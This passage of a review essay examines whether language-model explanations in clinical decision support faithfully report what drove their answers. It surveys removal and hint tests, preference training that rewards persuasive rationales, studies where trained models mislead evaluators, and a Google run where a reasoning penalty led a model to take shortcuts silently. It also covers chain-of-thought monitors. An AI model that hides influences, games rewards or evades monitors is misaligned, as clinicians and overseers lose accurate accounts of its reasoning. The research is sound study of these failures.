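Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model responds to convincing views without reliably distinguishing correct ones from incorrect ones. Their other results suggest that it can distinguish them to some extent. On the 92 questions it first got wrong, a valid argument for the right answer corrected it 93.5% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the right answer alone. The 93.5% is also far above the 31.2% for the other set of questions, although the two sets differ in difficulty and different authors wrote the arguments. A model that ignored colleagues'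 views would have kept nearly all of those 92 mistakes.

So being influenced isn't in itself a fault, but faithfulness depends on whether the model disclosed the influence. The experiment can't show whether it did. GPT-4o had to reply in a fixed format that included its chosen option, whether it had changed its mind, its confidence, a recommended action and a level of urgency, but had no field for reasons. The researchers also did not check whether the recommended action mentioned the clinician.

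The doctor who typed the argument would know why the model's answer changed, but the next reader might not. Suppose a junior doctor wrongly suspects a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and argues for it, and the model changes its answer to match. The consultant then finds the same diagnosis in the doctor's note and in the software's output, and mistakes them for two independent opinions. An explanation that listed only breathlessness and a fast pulse would be correct but would strengthen that mistake, while one that mentioned the junior doctor's argument would prevent it.

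### Deleting the facts that an explanation cites

Afolabi and colleagues reported from their removal test that only about 10% of reasoning steps affect the answer. For each of 100 questions, the model gave up to five steps, and each step had to quote words from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with the word "redacted" and asked again.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
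|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the full question | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Removals that made a right answer wrong ("damage") | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Removals that made a wrong answer right ("rescue") | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Correct after a removal, on average | 90% | 78% | 84% |

Because the rescue rates are higher than the damage rates, the paper concludes that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, which would suggest that the cited facts were often worse than useless. That conclusion is mistaken. The damage rate applies to the questions a model first got right and the rescue rate to those it got wrong, and there were far fewer of the latter: 8 for ChatGPT, 14 for Claude and 11 for Gemini. ChatGPT lost 5% of 92 questions, or 4.6 on average, and gained 31% of 8, or 2.5. All three models became less accurate when facts were missing.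 (The paper's text puts Claude's drop at 1 point, but its table gives 8, which fits the damage and rescue rates.)

The 10% figure also needs careful interpretation, because the test deletes a fact from the question and the remaining facts may be enough for the same answer. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) note in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the test can't distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one.

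In the paper's own example, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin with silver hair, and large bubbles containing microbes inside his white blood cells. The right answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder, and the model cited all three findings. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned that the boy had been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections". Even if they had removed every mention of the infections, the other two findings would have remained as strong clues to the diagnosis.

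Suppose a model gives each of three findings 3 points and makes the diagnosis when the total reaches 5. The full case scores 9, and removing any one finding leaves 6, so the answer never changes. An explanation citing all three would be faithful but score zero on the removal test. The engineer with the invented X-ray avoided this problem by recording how far the probability fell, which can reveal a finding's contribution even when the diagnosis stays the same. Afolabi and colleagues recorded only the chosen letter. They describe their figure as a lower bound because it misses combinations of steps. Chance pushes the figure up, because models at default settings sometimes answer an identical question differently.

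#### Three measures on 150 questions

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, applied a similar removal test to six models and 150 exam questions, along with two other measures:

- The Explanation Stability Index is the average similarity between explanations when the model answers the same question ten times.
- The Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of cited concepts whose removal from the question changes the answer. If the model cites five and three of them change it, the score is 0.6.
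- The Perturbation Stability Score measures how well answers survive rewording. Its main component is the share of three paraphrases that leave the answer unchanged.

Bolla and colleagues removed concepts that models had cited in their reasoning and found that about a quarter of them changed the answer when removed. The share was 21% when the model's answer was right and 40% when it was wrong, which they call a correctness paradox. Models that gave the same answer every time also had lower faithfulness scores. They suggest that a model can reach right answers by shortcuts and then justify them with medical language.

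A simpler explanation is that a model uncertain between two options may switch after any edit, whether or not the deleted concept mattered. Models are also more uncertain on questions they get wrong. The study's figures allow a rough check because the paraphrases were supposed to keep every clinical detail.

| Model | Answer changed after a cited concept was removed | Answer changed after rewording |
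|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing something the model had cited. A paraphrase alters more words than a deletion, and some of these paraphrases lost information (one turned a small jaw and a cleft palate into "distinct facial features"). Still, the faithfulness score counts every changed answer, when it should count only the changes beyond those a harmless edit would cause.

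In the worked example, two of the three concepts scored as causal are DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland. The model inferred both, and neither appears in the case as the paper presents it, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

The study also reports that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14%. Much of the difference between models must therefore come from variation between runs, so the low overlap doesn't by itself show that they reached the same answers for different reasons.

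Matton and colleagues (2025) designed a more careful method. As Bolla and colleagues describe it, a second language model rewrites the question, replacing each concept with a realistic alternative so that the text has no gaps, and a statistical model estimates how much each concept affects the answer. Researchers can then compare those effects with what the explanation emphasises. The method takes more computation and depends on the second model changing only the intended concept.

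### Changing a fact in the case

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical exam questions by negating a finding, changing the patient's age or sex, or swapping words such as "mild" and "severe". In one question they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". The model still discussed the acute illness in its chain of thought and recommended the same drug.

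The next table groups the results for 11 open-weight models by whether the chain of thought mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed. The paper reports the overall rate of mentions and two of the four figures, and the other two can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| New fact not mentioned | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| New fact mentioned | 7.6% | 2.9% |

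The paper emphasises the 72.9% of cases in which the reasoning did not mention the edit and the answer did not change. But keeping the answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither thought the correct answer had clearly changed. The new fact may also have influenced the chain of thought without appearing in it.

The 16.6% is smaller but more worrying, because the edit changed the answer and the reasoning did not mention the fact that had changed it. Two of the 11 models produced about half of these cases, and one of the two got only 24% of the original questions right. All 11 were small by current standards. *MamaBench*, a benchmark described by Jiang and colleagues, would suit this kind of test better because it pairs 217 cases in maternal and child health with near-copies in which one altered finding does change the correct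 diagnosis. So far it scores only the answers, not the reasoning behind them.

Xu, Gao and colleagues also edited the chains of thought by cutting them short, deleting or reordering steps, and replacing decisive words. For 11 of the 14 models in this part of the study, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points. Asking nine of the models to answer without any reasoning barely changed the median accuracy. The models could still see the question, so they could have ignored the damaged reasoning and worked out the answer again.

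Reasoning that did not drive a model's answer has been called "decorative". This differs from unfaithful reasoning, which must misdescribe what did drive the answer. A decorative explanation resembles the notes of an experienced doctor who recognises pneumonia at a glance and writes down the reasons afterwards. It may be medically sound and worth reading, but a hospital can't assume that the model would have answered differently if the reasoning had been faulty.

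### What physicians and lay people noticed

In their last experiment, Afolabi and colleagues had the three models answer 30 questions that the public had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The physicians saw clear differences, giving ChatGPT 4.03 for medical accuracy and 4.19 for completeness, and Claude 3.65 and 3.24. The lay people rated all three models favourably and about equally for trustworthiness, clarity and usefulness. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when those answers were more accurate and complete.

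The physicians rated whether the replies were correct, complete and safe, which does not measure faithfulness, although the paper presents it that way. The ratings suggest that patients have trouble telling better medical answers from worse ones, but the evidence is slight because there were only five physicians and ten lay people, with only moderate agreement within each group.

### Whether incomplete reasoning is still informative

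Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint it was given. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the position stated in its title. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) replied that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to re-examine option C, find a real sign of C in the case, and change its answer from A to C because of that sign. The reasoning then accurately reports the sign that led to the change and leaves out only why the model re-examined C. But without the hint, the model might have read the same sign and still answered A, in which case the sign alone was not enough to change the answer.

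Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B had followed a cue without mentioning it. They cut each chain off at regular points, attached the part before the cut to a copy of the question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any pull towards the wrong answer therefore had to come from the reasoning itself.

The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning with fabricated evidence, and almost three-quarters of the way through with a bare assertion. In these cases the reasoning contributed to the answer, because it carried the influence of a cue it never mentioned. The late shift after an assertion is harder to interpret, since models may commit to any answer late, and the study had no comparison with uninfluenced reasoning.

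A conclusion that the preceding steps don't support can be a sign that something other than the clinical evidence steered a model's answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, look for such signs, and set it to raise false alarms on 5% of uninfluenced answers. When it read OSS-120B's chain of thought, it caught 46% of the corrupted answers, or 78% after the researchers described the typical signs. They had partly derived those signs from the same data, so the 78% figure is probably too high. When it read only the visible responses, it never caught more than 32%.

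Young cites Baker and colleagues and the evaluation group METR, who also argue that, on general tasks, a chain of thought can be incomplete and still be very informative for monitoring. Monitors do best when a task is hard enough that the model has to write its reasoning down. Chains of thought may therefore be least informative on exam questions that a model can answer without any reasoning. Jiang and colleagues found no removal test on free-text reasoning over a patient's full records, a task hospitals would care about more than exam questions.

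Even a monitor with a good detection rate would raise many false alarms. If one answer in every 100 were corrupted, a monitor that read the chain of thought and caught 78% of the corrupted ones would raise about six alarms per 100 answers, about five of them false. A hospital that could monitor only the visible responses would get nearly as many alarms and miss at least two-thirds of the corrupted answers.

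## Whether training pushes explanations towards persuasion

A model's explanation often omits the cue that changed its answer, possibly because of how companies train models. If people score explanations by how convincing they are, training will make explanations more convincing, but more faithful only if faithful ones also score well.

### How preference training works

Preference training means training a model towards outputs that human raters, or a model imitating them, score highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it for chatbots, and *PrivMedChat* (2026) applies it to medical dialogue. The usual steps are these:

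1. Developers train the model to imitate good examples. In medicine, this mostly teaches it a suitable tone and common patterns of clinical reasoning.
2. Raters judge the model's replies. They may approve or reject a reply, choose the better of two, or comment in their own words.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. If raters preferred one reply to another, it has to give the preferred one a higher score.
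4. Developers adjust the first model so that it writes replies with high scores.

The last step usually includes a brake. Developers maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(trained model, starting model),

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply *y* to prompt *x*, KL measures how far the trained model's replies have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the brake. *PrivMedChat* calls this constraint critical in medicine because it helps prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

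Raters often disagree. Lodoen and Orchard cite agreement rates of 76% among raters whom OpenAI selected for agreeing with each other, and 63% among Anthropic's raters. The reward model learns to favour whatever tends to sway most raters, which can include a confident tone as well as accuracy.

### Where acceptance can enter

Doctors' acceptance can influence training through the scores given to explanations. A company might ask physicians which of two rationales they find more convincing, then train a reward model on their answers to score far more rationales than they could read. Software in daily use can supply another kind of score by recording whether a doctor clicked "accept" or overrode the advice. According to Lodoen and Orchard, chatbot companies already ask users to choose between two replies and use the choices to train new reward models.

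Buyers can also push explanations towards persuasion, even if training does not. If hospitals try several products and keep the one their doctors trust most, products with less persuasive explanations will lose sales.

Some companies might deliberately optimise explanations for acceptance, because they believe their advice is good and doctors reject too much of it. They would know what they had optimised, and a hospital could ask them to defend it. Other companies could do the same by accident. For example, a product team might try two styles of rationale, keep the one that doctors override less often, and conclude that it is clearer. About 300 decisions with each style would usually be enough to detect a difference between 70% and 80% acceptance. The team could not tell from those records which style was more faithful, so it could choose the less faithful one without knowing it.

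### An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A model can explain its advice faithfully or unfaithfully. Doctors accept the advice 70% of the time with a faithful explanation and 80% of the time with an unfaithful one. The model earns 1 point whenever a doctor accepts. Somebody also checks the explanations, detects an unfaithful one with probability *d*, and deducts a penalty of *p* points. The average rewards are

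faithful: 0.70
unfaithful: 0.80 − *d* × *p*.

Training favours the unfaithful explanation unless the detection rate *d* multiplied by the penalty *p* is greater than 0.10. If the checker detects half of the unfaithful explanations, any penalty above 0.2 points is enough. If it detects one in 20, the penalty has to exceed 2 points, which is twice the value of an acceptance. If it detects none, no penalty is large enough.

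If checkers also penalise faithful explanations by mistake, with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*d* − *f*) × *p* > 0.10. A checker who is only guessing penalises both kinds equally often, so the penalty cancels out.

The brake limits how far training moves the model, but does not change the direction. In theory, the best model under the formula above multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(r/β). Suppose the model at first writes the two kinds of explanation equally often and nobody detects the unfaithful ones. With a weak brake (β = 0.05), it ends up writing the unfaithful kind 88% of the time. A strong brake (β = 0.5) reduces this to 55%, but would hold back useful changes just as much.

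The 10-point gap will not exist in every case. When a network has relied on a consolidation, the faithful explanation is also the convincing one. The gap appears when the real reason, such as the scanner's mark, would make a doctor doubt the network's conclusion, which is also when the doctor most needs to know the real reason.

Training could also close the gap by changing how the model reaches its answers. If a language model is rewarded more for explanations about the lungs, it might start to rely more on the lungs when it makes a diagnosis. This can't happen when a separate model writes the rationale, because rewarding that model doesn't change the diagnostic network.

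### When a rater could detect an unfaithful explanation

A radiologist can see from the X-ray whether a consolidation is there, but not whether the network relied on it. To find out, she would need other evidence, such as the network's output with the scanner's mark covered, and someone would have to suspect that the network was using the mark before running that test.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested what happens when the reward model has only the text. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, maths problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, and told it not to use them. In another task, the model had to fill in "his" or "her" in a sentence about someone's profession without relying on stereotypes. They measured the model's reliance on the forbidden information by removing that information and running the model again. They also counted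 how often the model acknowledged using it in its reasoning.

Before the researchers used a reward model to steer the language model, having the solution already raised its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of answers that acknowledged using the solution rose by only 1.6 points. The reward model gave high scores to correct answers that didn't mention the solution and lower scores to those that admitted using it.

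The researchers then had the model write 16 replies to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best. In the profession task, stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%. The part of this that depended on naming the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, but acknowledgements rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. The maths result is less clear, because accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and acknowledgements fell from 2.7% to 1.7%, but the contribution of the forbidden solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. Most of the extra accuracy therefore came from something other than the forbidden solution.

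Ferreira and colleagues also trained models on the reward model's choices. In seven of eight comparisons, reliance on the forbidden information increased, while acknowledgements of it increased by less or decreased.

The prompts in these tasks deliberately created a conflict by including useful information and an instruction to ignore it. A similar conflict arises for a medical model whenever a feature predicts the answer but doctors would not accept it as a reason, such as a patient's race or a colleague's guess in the notes.

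Scoring each step of the reasoning separately may not solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models trained this way that learned to write steps that were rated as sound by the reward model but had no connection to the final answer.

### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

The best-known experiment on this question is not medical, and researchers have since challenged it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested small language models before and after preference training. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote computer programs. For the question-answering model, the researchers used two reward models in turn, a general one based on chatbot users' preferences and one trained on people's judgements of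 similar answers and arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how people checked programs.

People then judged whether the outputs were correct. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes and access to the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes and the option to run the code. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

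| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but evaluators approved far more of the wrong ones. With the task-specific reward model, their judgements became less accurate than chance. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, so they had not become lazier. The trained model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the resulting model misled people far less often.

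#### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the question-answering model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The training program cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received only the question, the options and the argument, without the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it against the text.

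Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes were more convincing than before. The programming result also looks more reliable than the others. About a third of the programming problems were cut short too, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

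A version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage imitates real raters, who don't have time to check long documents. This fairly describes some rating work, but the original paper did not mention it, and many readers took the set-up to be standard practice.

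A physician who rates rationales quickly, without the patient's chart, is in much the same position as the reward model without the passage. Giving her the chart should help training reward correct advice, as the full passages did. But the chart doesn't show what drove the model's output, so she would still be judging a rationale's faithfulness by how it sounds.

Chandna and colleagues also distinguish annotators paid to rate outputs from ordinary users. They accept that rewarding human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and write that this has already happened in real products through user feedback. A doctor's clicks and overrides are user feedback, so a company that trained on them would be using the riskier kind.

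### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google reported a case in which training directly affected a model's stated reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for getting a good grade without doing the task as intended was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused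 the model to mention them less often.

If the 26% increase reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number taken openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% drop would then have come from the model writing less about each shortcut. An engineer who counted only mentions would have thought the model was behaving much better.

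This was one small run, unrelated to medicine and not part of any model that Google released, but it is still the most direct evidence that pressure on an explanation can make it less faithful. The medical equivalent would be telling raters to mark down explanations that cite something irrelevant to the patient's illness. They would penalise an explanation that cites a "portable-scanner mark in the corner" but not one that cites "consolidation in the right lower lobe". A model can avoid the penalty either by no longer relying on the mark or by relying on it without mentioning it, and raters who see only the text would reward both equally.

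Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A maker of clinical software could follow the same policy for a chain of thought that doctors never see. The policy is harder to apply to the rationale doctors do see, because the maker is selling that text and will want people to rate it.

### What developers have rewarded in medical models

Several recent projects report how they trained or assessed a medical model, and they differ in how much they relied on people's opinions.

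*PrivMedChat* describes a reward model that is meant to approximate clinical preferences such as safety, correctness, empathy and telling patients when they need more urgent care. *ClinAlign* (2026) involved physicians more closely. GPT-5.1 drafted a scoring guide for each medical question, and physicians selected, revised and extended the drafts, which produced 7,034 examples. Because writing guides for every question is expensive, the researchers and physicians also compiled 119 general principles, organised by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task.

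Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) write in *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* that Alibaba's QuarkMed already serves millions of users. They first rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify, and then for honesty, helpfulness, consistency and compliance. In the common definition that Lodoen and Orchard summarise, an honest model gives accurate information and expresses suitable uncertainty. A true statement about the woman's consolidation would satisfy that definition even if the consolidation had not affected the output, so rewarding honesty defined this way does not necessarily reward faithfulness.

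Other developers did not base the reward on opinions. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) describes a diagnostic model that was rewarded for reaching the correct final answer. When two approaches were equally correct, the one that asked physicians for more help received a smaller reward. Neither persuasive wording nor an accurate account of the model's reasoning would have increased the reward.

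Ratings can also influence which version of a model developers keep after training. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians compared a trained model with the unmodified Gemini 3.5 Flash on 97 simulated cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases and for the completeness of its questions to the patient in 90.7%. For empathy and tone, they preferred it in 29.9% and the original in 8.2%, with the rest tied. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes similar side-by-side comparisons of chest X-ray reports. Neither paper shows that the developers trained on these assessments. But a team that releases whichever version clinicians prefer is still selecting for what clinicians like, and the readers in Kayser's chest X-ray study liked the explanations that misled them most.

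None of these accounts describes a clinical product trained on whether doctors or patients accepted its advice. But they cover only a handful of projects, and a company could train on override rates without disclosing it. The claim that acceptance is already shaping clinical explanations is therefore an inference from how rewards work and from experiments outside medicine. The evidence is better for the weaker claim that developers have not been rewarding faithfulness. A model could score well on safety, correctness, empathy and completeness even if its explanations were inaccurate about what drove its answers.

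### What expert raters and checks of correctness change

Defenders of preference training can reply that medical developers can pay specialists to rate explanations, give them the full chart and enough time, and have them mark false statements down heavily. Developers can also reward the model for correct diagnoses, and that reward doesn't depend on how persuasive the explanation is.

These measures should help a good deal. The replication by Chandna and colleagues suggests that training improves accuracy when the relevant facts are available for scoring. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* also cites a comparison in which adding human feedback to ordinary training produced relative improvements of 5% in classification, 10% in answering questions and 15% in summarising. If the advice is nearly always right, a persuasive explanation will seldom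 mislead anyone. However, Li and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong marking is often insufficient in medicine, where many questions have no single answer to check against.

Checking that explanations are correct does not ensure that they are faithful. In the earlier illustration, suppose 30% of the unfaithful explanations contain a false medical statement, and expert raters catch every one and deduct a full point. The average reward for unfaithful explanations drops from 0.80 to 0.50, below the 0.70 for faithful ones. But the other 70% of unfaithful explanations contain only true statements, and if doctors accept those just as often, they still earn 0.80. Training would eliminate the false statements and favour true ones that had little to do with the output.

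That would help patients, since a doctor could at least trust the explanation's account of the case. But it would also remove the errors that sometimes alert a careful reader to wrong advice.

Experts may also be stricter than lay people about faithful explanations that sound bad. A radiologist knows that a scanner's mark is no reason to diagnose pneumonia, so she would give "portable-scanner mark in the corner" a low score. In the illustration's terms, *f* would be higher than *d*, and a bigger penalty would make matters worse. She could avoid this by scoring the advice and the explanation separately, and giving credit for an accurate report of a bad reason. To do that, she would need evidence from outside the text that the report was accurate.

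## Whether faithful explanations can be produced, and whether they would help clinicians

Raters cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful from its text alone, but an automated hint test can collect the missing evidence. Researchers have started to build such tests into training, with some success on short non-medical questions. Whether a faithful explanation would help a doctor is a separate question, and the best-known experiment on it was discouraging.

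### Rewarding a model for disclosing what changed its answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One of their examples asks why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The options are to be helpful and to take credit, and the model chooses the first. The method then works like this:

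1. Insert a word or phrase, such as "secretly" before "stayed late", and ask again. If the answer changes, the insertion counts as influential.
2. Give the model the changed question and its new answer, and have it write an explanation.
3. Search the explanation for the inserted words.
4. Give a reward of 1 if the insertion was influential and the explanation mentions it, or if it was not influential and the explanation leaves it out. Otherwise give 0.
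5. Do this for 16 explanations of each question, and adjust the model towards the ones that scored above the group's average.

Half of the insertions in the training data were influential, so a model that mentioned all of them, or none, would earn only half the possible reward. The reward doesn't depend on how the explanation sounds, so a convincing account of Jordan's generosity earns nothing if inserting "secretly" changed the answer and the account doesn't mention it.

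Cheah and colleagues scored the models by the correlation between influence and mention, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The untrained models scored near zero. After training, Llama scored 0.536 and Qwen 0.404 on inserted random words. On hints such as a teacher's supposed opinion, they scored 0.664 and 0.607. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, 0.664 would mean that the explanation treated the hint correctly in about 83% of cases. (The paper gives exactly the same two figures for a different kind of training and a different test, so one pair may be a copying error.)

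The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but mostly not to other kinds of influence. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training only on random words, but training it on hints did not help with random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that a model trained to disclose a colleague's guess would also disclose its reliance on a diagnosis copied from an old note. Engineers would have to think of each influence in advance, and they may miss the most dangerous ones.

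As with any hint test, an explanation can also pass this check and still misreport everything else. Before training, the researchers determined which insertions were influential, and they did not update this as the model changed, so some of the improvement may come from changes in the model's answers instead of better disclosure. The trained models wrote shorter explanations, which are less likely to mention the wrong thing but may omit context that a reader needs.

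#### Larger models and other methods

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a related method on models with up to 235 billion parameters. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts what it would have answered without a cue, such as a professor's opinion. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the researchers train it on the new version. They measured how well a monitor could detect a cue's influence by

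√(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared).

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases it should flag and clears 90% of those it shouldn't scores about 85%. Training raised this score by 35 points, but predictions improved by only 2 points for more general changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance.

Training did not help with cues that argue against an option. In medicine, a note that a blood clot is "unlikely" could lead a model to wrongly rule one out, and its reasoning might never mention the note. Hase and Potts also did not try to stop models from following cues, so a trained model may still base its answer on a misleading cue even when its reasoning mentions that cue.

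These methods have a model explain itself, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to prefer that to using an unrelated model. The researchers trained several models to describe what features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to, using measurements from inside it as the correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features. A version of Llama almost nine times as large scored 64 or 74, depending on how the researchers connected the two models. Close relatives of the same size did as well as Llama 3.1 8B, so similarity to the model being explained seems to matter more than ability. A hospital that pairs a diagnostic network with a powerful but unrelated language model may therefore get fluent explanations that give little insight into the network.

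*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies the same idea to general statements. It rewards a model when the model's description of how it handles a type of request predicts its behavior on actual requests. For example, if a medical model states that it ignores a patient's insurance status, engineers could test that claim on many cases.

None of these experiments involved a medical model. They show that training can make explanations more faithful about influences that engineers know how to insert or remove, which is much less than a full account of how a model reached its answer.

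### Training on approximately faithful explanations

Giving a model thousands of faithful explanations to imitate would be simpler, but nobody can write them without knowing what influenced the model's outputs. Each model would also need its own set of explanations.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, made approximate ones instead. They blanked out each word of a short text in turn and calculated

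influence of a word = P(model's label, full text) − P(model's label, text without the word).

An explanation might name "hate" as the word that most influenced a model to label "I hate waking up early" as negative. The researchers trained two models on 50,000 such explanations, then tested each new explanation by blanking out the word it named and checking whether the model's label changed.

On one set of texts labelled by sentiment, training raised the share of the smaller model's explanations that passed this test from 12% to 30%, and the larger model's from 14% to 25.5%. High scores were impossible because most of the texts had no single word whose removal would change the label. Even the researchers' own explanations, which always named the most influential word, passed only 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The trained models therefore came fairly close to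 the best possible score for one-word explanations.

Training didn't always help. The smaller model's score fell from 25% to 20% when it labelled news stories by topic. But models trained to name the decisive word also got better at another style of explanation, rewriting a text so that their own label would change. This resembles telling a doctor what would change the advice.

### When attribution methods disagree

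The training data in this approach can only be as faithful as the method that picks the influential words, and different methods often pick different words. This can happen even when each method's calculation is correct.

Suppose software estimates that a patient has an 80% risk of suddenly getting worse, compared with 10% for someone with no abnormal findings. A high lactate level (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) or fast breathing adds 50 percentage points, but having both adds no more than having one. Low blood pressure adds 20.

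| Finding | Fall in risk when it alone is deleted | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 0 | 25 |
| Fast breathing | 0 | 25 |
| Low blood pressure | 20 | 20 |

Blood pressure is the only reason when findings are deleted one at a time, a method that shows whether the output would change if a measurement were a mistake. It is the least important finding by Shapley values, which divide up the credit for the whole 70-point increase. If a screen lists "main factors" without saying which method it used, the doctor has to guess what the list means.

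Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about such disagreements. The clinicians considered software that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient will trigger a hospital's early-warning score. For each of two real patients, they saw the three factors that each of two methods ranked highest. For one patient, the vital sign that later triggered the alarm was the first method's top factor but was not among the second method's three. For the other patient, both methods listed the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

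The disagreement didn't worry most participants, provided the alert was accurate. Several said they would examine the patient whatever the explanation, and one senior doctor noted that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. This is sensible for an alert meant to bring someone to the bedside. But every prediction in the study was correct, so the interviews can't show what clinicians would do if the methods disagreed about a false alarm.

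Participants also tended to trust explanations that matched their own reasoning, which is a test of plausibility. If an explanation matches the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, it was right about the patient, but the software might still have relied on something else.

#### Correcting the explanation instead of the model

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, ran into the same problem with a network that recommends insulin doses. Two standard explanation methods identified influences that conflicted with medical knowledge. The researchers built a third method that fits an explanation to the network's outputs but penalizes it for breaking medical rules. Three experts helped refine the rules.

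In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been halved and their blood sugar had then risen. According to the first version of the explanation, this combination had lowered the recommended dose. The experts considered that wrong because the combination should raise the dose, and according to the final version, it had raised it. The network had not changed. If the combination really had lowered the dose, the corrected explanation hid a fault that doctors needed to know about.

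Experts rated 74% of the items in the final explanations as fully correct, compared with 53% in the initial ones. These ratings can't show whether the explanations also became more faithful. When an explanation contradicts medical knowledge, either the explanation or the network may be at fault, and engineers should find out which before they change the explanation.

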